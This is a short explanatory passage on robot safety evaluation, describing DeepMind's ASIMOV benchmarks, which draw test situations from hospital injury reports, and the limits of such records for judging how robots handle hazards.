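Safeguards based on distance or unfamiliarity may not stop a robot that carefully puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove. To recognise the danger, a system needs information about what hot stoves do to plastic. Developers can write down such hazards themselves or take them from records of past accidents. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmarks, which test whether AI models for robots recognise undesirable situations. The researchers generated some of these situations from hospital injury reports.

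Reports of injuries that sent people to hospital may describe hazards that no evaluator thought of, such as a particular way to get scalded. Developers can turn such a report into a test scene, a question for evaluators or a rule for a safety filter. However, a model that answers questions about a hazard correctly may still control a robot arm badly, because the robot has to detect the hazard in its own camera images and choose another movement in time.

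Hospital records also leave out near misses and include few injuries from machines that hardly anyone owns yet. Almost all the recorded injuries happened while people did the work, and people do it differently from robots. Someone who shuts a drawer on a child's fingers feels the resistance, hears the scream and lets go, so the recorded injury is a bruise, but a robot that doesn't react to the resistance or the scream may keep pushing.
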